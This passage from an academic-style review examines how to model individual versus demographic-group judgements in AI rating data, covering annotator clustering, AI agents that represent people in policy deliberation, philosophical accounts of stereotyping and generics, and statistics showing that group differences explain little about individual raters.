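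In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) ran 15 prediction methods on 46 English datasets, leaving out demographics. The number of ratings a person had given made no significant difference to how well the methods predicted that person, which offers some reassurance about modelling people who have given few ratings. Jiang and colleagues' survey result, which seems to conflict with this, came from giving a model more answers from the same people. Lowmanstone and colleagues instead compared people who had rated a lot with people who had rated little, and those people may differ in other ways, so their study doesn't show that extra ratings are useless.

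The choice of questions may matter more than the number. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) describes work by Kanclerz and colleagues in which a model given a few of each person's ratings of highly controversial texts clearly outperformed one that ignored who was rating. This makes sense, because a text that everyone rates alike doesn't help distinguish one person from another. By contrast, *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) cites an attempt to train separate classifiers of moral judgement on subsets of annotators, in which the predictions varied widely because data was scarce.

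Past ratings are also a useful guide only if the person would judge the same way again. In *Activating the Annotator* (Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed, 2026), 104 people rated ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender. Before rating, 60 of them talked briefly with a chatbot about their own experience of the topic and received a written summary of what they had said. They rated the posts as more harmful than the other 44 did (3.12 against 2.78 on a five-point scale) and agreed less with one another. Because different people took part in each condition, the study can't show that anyone changed their mind, and some participants may have sensed what the researchers hoped to find. Still, it suggests that a model trained on someone's ratings learns how they judged under one set of instructions, which may differ from how they would judge after thinking about their own experience.

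### Agents that speak for one person

Ratings record a person's conclusion but not the reasons for it. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Google DeepMind researchers Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tried to supply the reasons by giving each person an AI representative. This agent interviewed the person about a question of AI policy, then argued for their position in a discussion with other agents. After each round, a separate agent drafted a policy, which the agents could criticise in the next round. Unlike simulated jurors in jury learning, the representatives exchange arguments with each other and work from instructions given by the people they represent.

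The main experiment had 746 American participants. Each took part, in random order, in three processes for dividing an AI safety budget among four priorities. On privacy, for instance, the priorities included limits on government surveillance and consent for the use of personal data. In one process, the participant joined a discussion with four AI agents playing other people. In another, an agent interviewed the participant and spoke in the discussion in their place. In the third, a single AI model interviewed the participant and wrote the budget alone.

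Participants gave direct discussion an average satisfaction of 7.6 out of 10, their own agents 6.9 and the single model 6.1, so the agents closed a little more than half of the gap between the single model and direct discussion. Anthis and colleagues report that the agents closed 68 percent of the gap on a satisfaction questionnaire that followed each process, and 82 percent of the gap in perceived fairness. Participants generally agreed that their agent had represented their opinions accurately, though one described the agent as "steamrolled" and another complained of having no agency after such a short interview.

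The study is good evidence that people will accept this kind of representation, at least for a budget exercise with nothing at stake. It is weaker evidence on whether the agents represent people well, because only the participants judged that. The other voices in each discussion were simulated, so the study didn't test what happens when hundreds of real people send agents that disagree. It also didn't compare the agents with a discussion among humans. Participants were evenly split when Anthis and colleagues asked which of the two they would prefer.

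Giving everyone an agent does not give everyone equal influence. In 5,947 discussions among agents for simulated people, the final budget came closer to a person's wishes when their agent wrote longer messages, cooperated less, stated its preferences in numbers or spoke later. Agents built on Claude had the most influence. People who know how to instruct an agent could therefore have more influence than people who don't. In the experiment with humans, participants with less cooperative agents also liked the process better relative to direct discussion, which gives everyone a reason to ask for a less cooperative agent. Anthis and colleagues suggest limiting how often each agent may speak, but have not tested this.

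When agents deliberate on people's behalf, people also lose part of the value of deliberation, because they aren't there to hear good arguments. Participants still changed their own budgets by 13.9 percentage points on average after the agents' discussion, compared with 15.4 when they took part directly. They evidently learned something from the process, though the gap suggests that people learn more by taking part.

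### Groups found from shared judgements

An evaluator with thousands of raters can't publish a separate result for each one, and may have good privacy reasons not to try. Many defenders of individual modelling therefore accept groups if the groups are based on how people judge. Sorensen and colleagues searched 100 value profiles for the set of two, four or eight that best predicted everyone's ratings when each rater was assigned the best-fitting profile in the set. This works even if the raters saw different texts.

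On DICES, the chatbot safety ratings, just two clusters kept 60 percent of the useful information in the raters' past ratings. They separated people who tolerate offensive language from people who react strongly to it, and they predicted ratings better than grouping raters by country did. When raters were divided into four clusters, the demographic groups were spread almost evenly among them. On OpinionQA, by contrast, one cluster consisted almost entirely of conservatives and another mostly of liberals, although the method used no political labels. Defenders can fairly conclude that when a familiar category matters for a task, it will often emerge without anyone assuming it. On hate speech, however, even eight clusters kept a much smaller share of the useful information than two did on DICES.

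The survey of values also supports modelling individuals. The best simple method in the table above used no demographics and matched each person to the people who had answered the other questions most similarly.

Clusters also help when some annotators have labelled few texts. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) grouped annotators by how often they agreed on texts they had in common, then trained one model per cluster. They compared this with training one model per person on 15 datasets, mostly in African languages, and clusters did better on 11. In the Nigerian Pidgin data, one of the 11 annotators had supplied 46 percent of the labels and another had supplied under 4 percent, too few to train a good model. The combined per-person models scored 24.0 out of 100, and the three combined cluster models scored 51.4. But Belay and colleagues scored both approaches against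 the majority vote, so their results show that clustering makes training more stable but not whether it preserves minority views.

Sorting people into the few clusters that best predict everybody's ratings favours patterns that many people share. If one rater in fifty judges a certain kind of joke differently because of what people like her have been through, she will probably end up in whichever large cluster fits her least badly. Nobody will notice this if the dataset doesn't record her demographic group. This is the most serious objection to dropping demographic categories, because a neglected group can disappear from the results without anyone deciding to exclude it.

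Individual models don't fully protect such people either. Lowmanstone and colleagues found that the more a person disagreed with other raters, the worse the methods predicted that person's ratings. For each standard deviation of extra disagreement, the squared error rose by about 0.025, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible error. Some of these raters may have been careless, and careless ratings are hard to predict. But if the others hold considered minority views, the methods work worst for the people they are meant to keep from being outvoted.

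Defenders can answer that demographic data may be a poor basis for predicting ratings and still be necessary for checking the predictions. Sorensen and colleagues say that collecting it can still be important for measuring disparities between groups and ensuring representation. Jiang and colleagues built such a check, which measures how much a model's accuracy varies between groups along 13 demographic dimensions. A version of GPT-4o and the largest Llama model they tested both predicted 63.7 percent of answers correctly, but the spread between groups was 2.9 points for GPT-4o and 1.9 for Llama.

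## The case that demographic categories invite stereotyping

Researchers who model individuals still use demographic categories to check their models, which produces a list of groups with a number for each. Some critics object to such lists because they fear that readers will turn a true figure about the raters into a belief about a whole group. If 55 percent of raters in group A and 45 percent in group B called a reply offensive, for example, readers might draw conclusions about what people in A are like. Philosophers disagree about whether a true, carefully worded statement about a group can wrong its members.

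### Two warnings from AI research

Some psychologists have proposed using language models in place of human participants. A researcher might tell a model to answer a questionnaire as a "White man", a "Black woman" or a "Chinese American". Lin (2024), in *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, lists six fallacies in the proposal and calls the one behind such prompts identity essentialization. Lin argues that researchers who prompt a model this way treat each label as if it described an innate, static and homogeneous group with its own set of behaviours. They overlook differences within the group and may exaggerate differences between groups.

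Lin recommends describing people more fully rather than ignoring identity, since race, gender and class shape people's experiences. In place of "Black woman", the researcher might write about a young entrepreneur in Atlanta who cares about sustainable fashion. This approach has limits because the researcher has to invent the extra details, and someone who holds a stereotype can write it into the profile. Lin concedes that a profile may reflect the researcher's assumptions about which parts of an identity matter.

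The criticism applies less directly to a table of ratings, where real people gave the answers and the label records which group they belonged to. But it applies fully once a developer uses a figure from the table to instruct a model, such as by telling it that people in group A dislike a certain kind of joke.

In *SPLITS! Flexible Sociocultural Linguistic Investigation at Scale*, Caplan, Chakraborty and Goldwasser (2025) warn that studying how groups differ in their language can encourage essentialism. They collected 9.7 million Reddit posts for such research, written from 2012 to 2018 by people in six groups, including Catholics, teachers and Black users. Their main safeguard is to sort the posts by 89 topics as well as by group, so that researchers compare groups discussing the same thing.

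In one study, the use of African-American Vernacular English varied more with topic than with race. Black users used its features in 3.16 percent of their posts about hip-hop but in only 0.33 percent of their posts on professional topics, compared with 2.00 and 0.23 percent for other users. The topic made roughly a tenfold difference, while Black users' rates were only about one and a half times those of other users. Non-Black users discussing hip-hop used these features about six times as often as Black users discussing professional topics.

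An evaluator could do the same with ratings by publishing separate figures for, say, medical advice and jokes about religion. If one kind of reply offends people in A more often and another offends them less often, readers will find it harder to conclude that the group is simply touchy.

Caplan and colleagues also prohibit any use of the data that scores or judges individuals by their perceived group. The Reddit users had not reported their demographics, so the researchers assigned them to groups by how much they posted in communities that few people outside the group used. They concede that this method favours people who are unusually involved in a Catholic or Black online community, and may amplify the differences between groups.

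Even with these precautions, Caplan and colleagues come close to the habit they warn against. They found that Jewish users discussing healthcare used terms such as "early detection" and "proactive" more than Catholic users did. They suggest that the pattern may reflect deeper cultural perspectives, and mention theological work contrasting Judaism's attention to the present world with Christianity's historical emphasis on the afterlife. They present this only as a starting point for experts, and a cultural explanation is not a claim about anyone's inborn nature, but a difference in vocabulary is thin evidence for one.

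The search method is another reason for caution. A language model proposed over 23,000 possible differences between groups, and about 2,300 passed a statistical test that roughly 575 would have passed by chance alone. Caplan and colleagues then looked for the ones that people would find unexpected, and a collection chosen that way makes groups look stranger to one another than they are.

### How a percentage becomes a trait

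The change from a statistic to a stereotype can happen in two short steps:

- 55 percent of the raters in A called this reply offensive.
- A find this offensive.
- A are sensitive.

Suppose 55 percent of the raters in group A find a reply offensive and 45 percent do not. Summarizing this result as "A find this offensive" leaves out the 45 percent who disagreed. Summarizing it as "A are sensitive" also leaves out the reply, and attributes the ratings to a trait of the raters.

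The two later sentences are generics, which are general statements without a word such as "some", "most" or "all". Counterexamples don't disprove them. *Linguistic stereotyping in natural language* points out that a single boy who doesn't play with trucks disproves "All boys play with trucks" but not "Boys play with trucks". Similarly, the raters in A who didn't mind the reply disprove "Everyone in A finds this offensive", but someone can keep asserting "A find this offensive" after meeting any number of them.

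The meaning of a generic is also unclear. Beeghly (2018), in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, summarises several theories. The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie distinguishes generics about the majority of a group, about what is characteristic of it, and about some striking property. A striking property may be rare, which is presumably why people accept "sharks attack swimmers" although very few sharks do. According to the linguist Ariel Cohen, a generic is true in an absolute sense if at least half the group has the property, and in a relative sense if the property is more common in the group than outside it.

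In Cohen's absolute sense, "A find this offensive" is true because 55 percent of A said yes, and "B find this inoffensive" is true because 55 percent of B said no, so a gap of ten percentage points produces two opposite generics. In the relative sense, "A find this offensive" would still be true if only 12 percent of A and 8 percent of B had objected. A speaker can defend the sentence in the relative sense while listeners take it to mean that most people in A were offended.

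Comparing groups side by side probably encourages stereotyping. In an experiment described in *Differentiation and Generic Sentences*, people accepted generic statements about a group more readily when the trait distinguished it from another group than when both groups shared the trait, but only for the group they encountered second. Evaluators often list the largest group first, so readers may take its answers as normal and form generics about the groups further down. This is a guess, since the experiment was not about rating tables, but evaluators could easily test it by changing the order of the rows.

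When two groups rate the same material differently, calling one group sensitive treats the other's ratings as normal. Ali and colleagues, for example, found that men rated chatbot answers as less toxic than women did. One could describe women as more sensitive to toxicity or men as overlooking it, and the ratings can't show which description is right.

Essentialism goes further and attributes the trait to an underlying cause. *When the Minority Thinks "Essentially" Like the Majority* compares this to gold, whose molecular structure causes its colour and other properties. People often think of ethnic groups and genders in a similar way, for example when they explain a man's competitiveness by saying that men are made like that. Leslie and the psychologist Marjorie Rhodes, among others, have argued that generic language helps spread such beliefs.

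Noyes and Keil (2020), in *There is no privileged link between kinds and essences early in development*, tested how strongly children connect social categories with essences. They taught 240 American children, aged four to nine, about an invented social category, using generic statements that described either biological or cultural properties of its members. In every condition, the children concluded that the properties were not accidental. But the four- and five-year-olds attributed them to how the members had been brought up. The older children attributed them sometimes to an essence and sometimes to upbringing, depending on which kind of property they had heard about.

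The result weakens the claim that generics automatically produce essentialism, but it doesn't show that they are harmless. Someone who hears "A find this offensive" will probably assume there is a reason, and even if they think the reason is upbringing, they may still expect the next member of A to be offended. The children also had no earlier opinions about the category, unlike adults reading about women or Muslims.

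Evaluators can at least avoid writing generics themselves. The sentence "55 percent of the raters in A called this reply offensive" keeps the number, the reply and the past tense, and is only a few words longer than a generic. But evaluators can't control how a journalist or a product manager will shorten it.

### Blum on false generalisations

Blum (2004), in *Stereotypes And Stereotyping*, defines stereotypes as false or misleading generalisations that people hold in a way that largely resists counterevidence. This is narrower than the broad sense of the word, which covers any characterisation of a group as a whole. Blum's definition includes "A are sensitive" but not the 55 percent figure.

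Blum rejects the common reply that the stereotype contains a kernel of truth because A did object more often. "The Irish are drunkards" implies that a large majority of Irish people drink too much, but they could have a higher rate of alcoholism than other groups while most of them drink moderately. "Drunkard" is also too vague and loaded for hospital statistics to confirm. "Sensitive" has the same problems, because it suggests that nearly everyone in A is sensitive in nearly every situation, and no rating of a single reply measures sensitivity.

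Blum warns critics of stereotypes not to deny sound statistics that compare groups. Figures on income, health or education by group are vital for judging how people are doing and whether a society treats them justly. Ratings of chatbot replies matter less, but they can serve a similar purpose when they show that a product works worse for some users.

Whether a generalisation is a stereotype also depends on how the person holding it responds to evidence. Blum imagines having learned as a child that Midwesterners are unfriendly, then dropping the belief after visiting the region and finding the usual mixture of people. The belief was unwarranted, but it was not a stereotype, because he gave it up. An evaluator could apply a similar test to colleagues who describe A as the sensitive group by showing them a batch of replies that offended B more than A. If they still describe A that way, they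 are stereotyping.

People can also stereotype without believing the generalisation. Blum's example is white pedestrians who hold their bags more tightly as a Black man passes, perhaps without noticing. A member of a safety team might sincerely deny that people in A are oversensitive and still close their complaints a little faster than other people's.

Blum thinks that every stereotype, flattering or not, makes it harder to see people as individuals, hides the variety within the group and makes its members seem more alien. He mentions teachers who overlook struggling Asian American students because they expect Asian Americans to do well. This suggests that stereotyping can harm B as well. If a developer decides that people in B don't mind a certain kind of joke, others may dismiss complaints from the 45 percent of B who do.

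Beeghly tests Blum's definition with a case from 1965. The managers of Dewey's, a Philadelphia lunch counter popular with young gay and transgender people, told employees not to serve troublemakers, and employees took this to mean anyone who looked queer. More than 150 people joined a sit-in, and a gay rights group handed out leaflets asking, in effect, that Dewey's judge people by how they behaved. Beeghly asks readers to suppose the young queer customers really were rowdier on average. Refusing to serve a quiet one would still have been wrong, even if the employees had been willing to change their minds after getting to know her.

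So people can wrong someone with a generalisation that is true and open to revision. Blum could accept this, because he says even valid generalisations raise questions about proper use. When he wrote, Latino students had the highest school drop-out rate of any major ethnic group in the United States. He argues that a teacher should not treat a particular Latino student as likely to drop out, but may reasonably watch more closely for signs of trouble and step in earlier. The example is helpful, but Blum doesn't give a general account of when using a true generalisation wrongs someone.

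### Eidelson on treating people as individuals

The legal scholar Benjamin Eidelson offers such an account. Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, argues that respecting someone's individuality does not require giving up generalisations. He bases individuality on autonomy, the capacity to make choices of one's own and, through them, to shape one's life. Treating someone as an individual then has two conditions:

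- Character: give reasonable weight to evidence of how she has shaped her own life, when that evidence is relevant and reasonably available.
- Agency: when predicting her choices, don't disparage her ability to make them for herself.

In *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness* (2020), Eidelson compares ignoring evidence of how people have shaped their own lives to judging a work of art while disregarding everything the artist did to the raw materials. In one of his examples, an employer ignores obvious signs that a job applicant with a criminal record has been rehabilitated. The employer may be relying on accurate statistics about reoffending, but still wrongs the applicant by leaving out what he has since made of himself.

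On this account, respect requires people to consider information about someone's choices, but it never requires them to ignore a true and relevant fact about her group, and sometimes it requires them to consider that fact. Suppose a graduate school treats an applicant's contacts with professors as a sign of initiative. Professors are more likely to answer white men, so the same number of contacts probably took more initiative from anyone else. An admissions committee that ignored race and gender would misjudge the individual applicants.

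A simpler rule would be to use all the relevant information one can reasonably get. The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen has proposed this as a definition of treating someone as an individual, and it would suit people who build predictive models. Beeghly objects that one can also fail to use all the available information about a cup without wronging it. The rule therefore needs an account of why people differ from objects, which Eidelson's appeal to autonomy supplies.

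Eidelson's account doesn't work well for people who lack access to better information. Beeghly imagines a bigot who passes a gay rights protest on a bus and thinks, "Degenerate pedophiles." He can't get off to learn about the protesters' lives, so he hasn't ignored any evidence that was reasonably available. He may also believe that they freely chose to act as they do, so he needn't doubt their capacity for choice. The thought meets both of Eidelson's conditions, yet it is plainly wrong. Eidelson can fairly answer that he never meant failure to treat people as individuals to explain every case, and that prejudice and harm are wrong for other reasons. But then his conditions can't serve as a complete test for an AI company.

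Munch and Knudsen, in *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, object that autonomy is the wrong basis for treating people as individuals. Locking someone up without justification violates her autonomy but doesn't obviously ignore her individuality. They argue that people should instead take notice of one another as agents with beliefs, desires and intentions. On their view, judging a person only by a social category such as race or gender, with no evidence of what she thinks or wants, ignores her individuality. This is stricter than Eidelson's rule, which allows a tentative inference from group membership when nothing better is available.

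Munch and Knudsen also distinguish categories from groups that can act. A committee can make a collective decision, but women or Black people as a whole cannot. This gives evaluators a reason to avoid sentences such as "A rejected this reply", because the raters in A answered individually and someone calculated the average afterwards. But if an organisation of disabled people debates a chatbot policy and votes against it, an evaluator who reports only the members' average score leaves out the organisation's collective decision.

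### Beeghly on clusters of wrongs, and Puddifoot's objection

In *What is a Stereotype?*, Beeghly defends a broad definition of stereotyping, which leaves open whether stereotyping is wrong. If a lost child in a supermarket sees someone in uniform and expects that person to help her, she has stereotyped a stranger by this definition, but she has done nothing wrong.

Beeghly therefore rejects the view that stereotyping is wrong whenever it fails to treat people as individuals. If judging someone by group membership is enough to count as this failure, the child is guilty of it. A definition narrow enough to exclude the child, such as Eidelson's, also excludes the bigot on the bus. Beeghly concludes that the complaint applies only to some bad cases, and that its force depends on other wrongs, such as disrespect.

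Beeghly's account (2025) of her book *What's Wrong with Stereotyping?* describes wrongful stereotyping as a cluster of wrongs that occur together for systematic reasons and target groups for violence and marginalisation. She starts one chapter with a photograph of the activist Barbara Gittings, who carried a sign in the 1960s demanding that homosexuals be judged as individuals. At that time the federal government dismissed gay employees as security risks, businesses could refuse to serve gay people and the police raided gay bars. Beeghly takes this demand seriously but thinks individuality was only part of what was at stake. An employer who dismissed a gay man after studying his life in detail would have treated him as an individual but still helped to keep gay people out of public service.

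The same statement can be harmless about one group and harmful about another. If a report says that left-handed raters call a reply offensive more often than right-handed raters do, few readers will care. If it says this about women and men, many readers will already know the stereotype of women as emotional and irrational, and some will have heard it used to dismiss complaints. The percentages may be equally accurate in both cases, so even a true, carefully worded statement can contribute to a wrong against members of a group when it gives people a new excuse to keep treating them badly.

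Puddifoot (2026), in her *Book Review* of Beeghly's book, calls its pluralism compelling but argues that it gives people no tools for settling disputes. Beeghly relies on the experience of people who have been stereotyped to identify the wrongs of stereotyping, and expects them to work out hard cases with social scientists and ethicists. Puddifoot points out that, on Beeghly's broad definition, everyone has been stereotyped, and many people claim to be marginalised. To give priority to those who have suffered the worst stereotyping, one must already know which stereotyping is worst. Beeghly also allows that the benefits of stereotyping can outweigh its wrongs, so two people may agree that an act was disrespectful and still disagree about whether it was justified.

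AI companies would run into this immediately. Some members of A may find a published offence rate demeaning, while others may be glad that somebody finally asked them. A company could reasonably use Beeghly's list of wrongs to find problems, but the list doesn't show which members' views to follow. The company could therefore still need a separate procedure, with someone accountable for the result, to decide what to do. Blum's and Eidelson's tests give more definite answers, partly because they leave out cases that Beeghly's list covers.

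### Four uses of the same finding

A company that finds the 55/45 split might publish it, recruit more raters from A because of it, adjust its chatbot's replies for users who say they belong to A, or adjust them for users the system guesses are in A. The table gives the verdict that each of the three accounts seems to imply for each action.

| Use | Blum | Eidelson | Beeghly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the figures | Acceptable with exact wording | Acceptable, since it judges no individual | Depends on A's position and existing stereotypes about A |
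| Recruit raters from A | Acceptable as extra attention | Acceptable if each rater's own answers count | Depends on how the company treats the raters |
| Adjust for a stated group | Wrong if it assumes that A are all offended | Acceptable if the system also gives weight to what it knows of the user's own choices | Stereotyping, but not always wrong |
| Adjust for a guessed group | Usually wrong | Wrong if the system could easily ask | Likely to be wrong where A already faces discrimination |

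All three accounts can permit the company to publish the figures. But Eidelson separates disrespect in the basic sense from disrespect by social convention, such as a rude gesture. Drawing a racial distinction may be consistent with recognising everyone's autonomy and still come across as demeaning because of the history of such distinctions. Beeghly would want to know about that history before the company published anything, so the exact wording that satisfies Blum may not be enough for her.

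Blum's teacher is a good model for recruiting raters. The finding gives the company a reason to pay closer attention to A, without assuming what any new rater will say. The practice still relies on an inference that American courts have treated with suspicion. In *Powers v. Ohio* (1991), the US Supreme Court held that a prosecutor had violated the rights of Black jurors by removing them because of their race. The majority said that race could not stand in for a juror's bias or competence. Justice Scalia dissented, writing that all groups tend to have particular sympathies and hostilities.

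Eidelson thinks a reasonable prediction about a group need not insult anyone, as long as it doesn't crowd out evidence about the person. Recruitment can easily meet this condition, because the new rater's own answers replace the prediction. The company breaches it if it then drops her as unreliable for disagreeing with A's average. On Beeghly's approach, it also matters how the company treats the people it recruits. If it sends the most offensive material to raters in A because they are good at spotting it, those raters do the unpleasant work for everyone else.

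*Adjusting for a stated group.* Suppose the chatbot can show either the original reply or a milder one, and A and B have equally many users. The milder reply suits anyone the original would offend, and the original suits everyone else. If the chatbot shows everyone the same reply, it gets 50 percent of users wrong. If it shows the milder reply to A and the original to B, it gets 45 percent wrong. That is an improvement of five percentage points, but it requires treating every member of A as someone the original would offend.

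Blum sees this as the mistake of turning a modest comparison into a rule about the whole group. Eidelson favours taking people's own statements of their racial identity seriously, as part of their character, but on his account the system must also give weight to a user's other choices, such as having asked for blunt answers or enjoyed similar jokes before. If a new user has said only that she belongs to A, Eidelson's account allows a tentative adjustment, whereas Munch and Knudsen would say that the system has no information that reflects her as an individual.

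A user's reason for mentioning her group also matters. Gittings wanted people at the protest to recognise her as a lesbian, and Beeghly sees nothing wrong with a passer-by who did so. Similarly, a user who says she is a Muslim when asking what to serve at a family celebration wants the chatbot to use that information, but a user who only ticked a box for her group when opening her account has not asked for milder jokes.

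The system might guess that a user belongs to A from her name, dialect or interests. If it guesses correctly four times out of five in both groups, making the same adjustment based on the guessed group gets 47 percent of users wrong, so the improvement shrinks from five percentage points to three. Many such guesses also rest on stereotypes about how people in A write or what they like.

Unlike the bigot on the bus, who could say he had no chance to talk to the protesters, a chatbot is already talking to the user and could ask whether she would like a milder version. Better evidence is therefore reasonably available, and Eidelson's character condition fully applies. The user can't easily correct a silent guess, because she doesn't know the system has made it. This gives the guess some of the fixity Blum objects to in human stereotypes, even if nobody at the company holds a rigid belief. Treating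 people according to their appearance or manner of speaking also has familiar dangers when their group faces discrimination, as gay people did at Dewey's. A system that guesses a user's sexuality might reveal it to someone reading over her shoulder.

The objection is to using the guess on her, but some other uses of guessed groups are easier to defend. For example, an evaluator might estimate which conversations involve users from A to check whether the chatbot gives them worse answers on average. Caplan and colleagues make a similar distinction by inferring people's groups for research but prohibiting judging individuals by them. The evaluator should still expect errors and, where practical, ask volunteers to state their groups.

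### What defenders of group reporting can answer

Defenders can reply that leaving out the groups doesn't stop people from generalising. If A supplies a tenth of the raters and B the rest, 46 percent of the whole pool calls the reply offensive. A developer who sees only that figure may conclude that users don't find the reply offensive. That conclusion is another generic, about a larger and vaguer group, and it is based mostly on B's ratings.

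Evaluators can also make misleading summaries harder to produce. Alongside group A's 55 percent, they can report the 45 percent who disagreed, the kind of reply that raters saw, and the kinds for which the difference disappeared or reversed. A reader could still stereotype group A as sensitive, but would have to ignore this information to do so. Publishing only the largest differences would make stereotyping much easier.

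A ban on using the figures to profile people is worth having for the same reason, though its effect is limited. Caplan and colleagues can state how others should use their data, but once a figure is public, a company can copy it into a chatbot's instructions. Evaluators could share the detailed ratings only with people who agree not to use them for profiling. A defender who accepts publication but objects to profiling should support some restriction of this kind.

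Demographic categories are hardest to defend when a result matches an existing stereotype. Young's view that social position shapes experience without fixing identity gives defenders a way to explain the difference, and Mansbridge would weigh the risk of essentialism against what the group stands to gain. Readers may still reject the explanation. If women objected to a reply more often than men, the evaluator might ask both groups to explain their ratings, then publish the reasons with the numbers. If some women say they objected because the reply repeats a threat they have received, the developer learns something useful, and their objection is much harder to dismiss as sensitivity.

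## Why group differences can be real yet say little about one person

A difference between groups can be real and still barely help predict one member's answer. For example, 55 percent of group A and 45 percent of group B might call a reply offensive, but these averages leave out most of the variation between individual raters.

### Three parts of one judgement

Wang and colleagues write each rating as a sum:

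y_ij = c(x_i) + δ(x_i, z_j) + ε_ij

Here y_ij is 1 if rater j calls item i offensive and 0 if not. The baseline c(x_i) is the share of a broad pool of people who would call the item offensive. The demographic deviation δ(x_i, z_j) is how much higher or lower that share is among people with rater j's demographic profile, z_j. The residual variation ε_ij is the rest of j's answer, and it averages zero among people with the same profile.

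If A and B are equally large, the baseline in the example is 0.50, and the deviation is +0.05 for A and −0.05 for B. For a member of A who says yes, the sum is 1 = 0.50 + 0.05 + 0.45. For a member of A who says no, it is 0 = 0.50 + 0.05 − 0.55. Either way, the residual is about ten times as large as the deviation.

Some of the residual reflects considered views that people form from their own experience, and some of it is inconsistency. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found in two datasets that neither demographics nor psychological traits predicted how inconsistent individual raters were. Recording more about each rater would therefore probably leave much of the residual unexplained.

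### What averaging removes

Suppose n members of A, all with the same profile, rate the same item. Their ratings share a baseline and a deviation, so the average is

ȳ_A = c + δ_A + (ε_1 + ε_2 + … + ε_n) / n

If the n residuals are independent and each has variance σ², their sum has variance nσ², because the variances of independent quantities add. Dividing a quantity by n divides its variance by n², so the average residual has variance nσ²/n² = σ²/n. Using four times as many raters therefore halves the typical error. Averaging doesn't change the baseline or the deviation, because each is the same for every rater being averaged.

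Independence means that knowing one rater's residual wouldn't help anyone predict another's. This fails if a company recruits everyone in A through the same online forum, or if they all rate the reply in a week when its subject is in the news. If ρ is the correlation between any two raters' residuals, the variance of the average residual becomes

(σ²/n) · [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

For any positive ρ, the variance of the average never falls below ρσ², however many people take part. With ρ at only 0.01, an average from 400 raters is about as precise as one from 80 independent raters. As more raters are added, the average approaches the group's view plus the effect of whatever the recruits happened to have in common, and no one can separate the two from the ratings alone.

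Ratings also aren't independent when the same people rate many items. If 25 people each rate 40 comments, they produce 1,000 ratings, but someone who is strict about one comment is probably strict about the next. Adding comments averages out her reactions to particular texts, but only adding people averages out her strictness. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three people scored the emojis that language models produced for a set of sentences. Differences between raters accounted for 29.1 percent of the variance from raters, sentences and noise, and leaving out any one rater could change which model came first.

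If an analysis ignores how strict each rater is, differences between a few people can look like group differences. Pei and Jurgens found effects of gender and age in POPQUORN, but their regression did not allow for some raters being stricter than others. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) gave each rater a separate baseline and found that no demographic attribute had a clear effect of its own. They think the change in method may explain the different result. Their method is also designed to shrink small and uncertain effects towards zero, so the result doesn't show that the groups are identical.

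### The 55/45 example in numbers

If the groups are the same size, half of all raters call the reply offensive. The variance of a yes-or-no answer with probability p is p(1 − p), here 0.25. Each group's average is 0.05 away from the overall average, so the variance between groups is 0.05² = 0.0025. Group membership therefore explains 1 percent of the variance, and the other 99 percent is among people in the same group.

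Picking one person at random from each group shows what this means for individuals:

| Member of A | Member of B | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive | Not offensive | 0.55 × 0.55 = 30.25% |
| Not offensive | Offensive | 0.45 × 0.45 = 20.25% |
| Same answer as B | Same answer as A | 49.5% |

About 30 percent of pairs differ in the direction that the averages suggest, 20 percent differ in the reverse direction, and half agree.

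Whether a study can detect the gap depends on the number of raters. With n independent raters in each group, the standard error of the gap is

√(0.2475/n + 0.2475/n)

where 0.2475 is 0.55 × 0.45, the variance within each group. For 400 raters per group this comes to 0.035, so the gap of 0.10 is about 2.8 standard errors, comfortably past the usual threshold of about two. For 25 per group the standard error is 0.141 and the gap is only about 0.7 standard errors. A study that small would find a significant difference roughly one time in ten. The racial groups in the smaller DICES set have between 13 and 25 raters, so the ratings of a single conversation could easily hide a true gap of ten points, or show one when the groups don't differ.

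Group membership explains 1 percent of the variance in the population whether a study has 25 raters per group or 400. Extra raters make an evaluator surer that the gap exists, but they don't make the label more informative about a person. With 40,000 raters per group, a gap of one percentage point would also be 2.8 standard errors, although group membership would explain only 0.01 percent of the variance. Statistical significance is about whether a difference is likely to be more than chance, which is separate from predictive power, or how much knowing the group improves a guess. *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (2024) points out that studies that find demographic effects on ratings often don't measure how much of the variation those effects explain.

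### The same models at three levels

In October 2026, Wang and colleagues tested whether demographic information that hardly helps predict individuals' answers is useful for predicting averages. They took the DICES, D3CODE and POPQUORN datasets, reduced every answer to offensive or not offensive, and had language models predict the answers. They gave only instructions to nine models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and open models with up to 122 billion parameters. They also trained four smaller open models, first on worked examples written by Claude Sonnet 5 and then by rewarding correct predictions of individual ratings.

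Each model ran in three versions. The first received only the text. It summarised the text, named any social norm the text might violate, estimated what share of a broad pool would find it offensive, and answered yes or no. The second also received the rater's demographic profile and predicted whether that person would be more offended than the pool, less offended or about the same. The third received the profile too, but reasoned in writing about how the person's group might read the text before answering.

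Wang and colleagues then scored the same yes-or-no predictions at three levels. For individuals, they compared each prediction with that rater's answer. For groups, they averaged the predictions for a group's members on each item and compared that with the average of the members' actual answers. For the population, they did the same with everyone who had rated the item.

| Models | Information used | Individuals: balanced accuracy | Groups: squared error | Population: squared error |
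|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Text only | 0.587 | 0.263 | 0.191 |
| Prompted | Text and profile | 0.589 | 0.230 | 0.132 |
| Prompted | Text, profile and reasoning about it | 0.588 | 0.235 | 0.128 |
| Trained | Text only | 0.583 | 0.198 | 0.120 |
| Trained | Text and profile | 0.580 | 0.179 | 0.095 |
| Trained | Text, profile and reasoning about it | 0.565 | 0.181 | 0.075 |

The profile made no consistent difference to accuracy for individuals, where guessing would score 0.5. Error fell by 9 to 13 percent for groups and by 21 to 38 percent for the population. These gains are clearest when the averages are kept as proportions. When Wang and colleagues converted the group averages back into a yes or no, the trained models scored the same with and without profiles.

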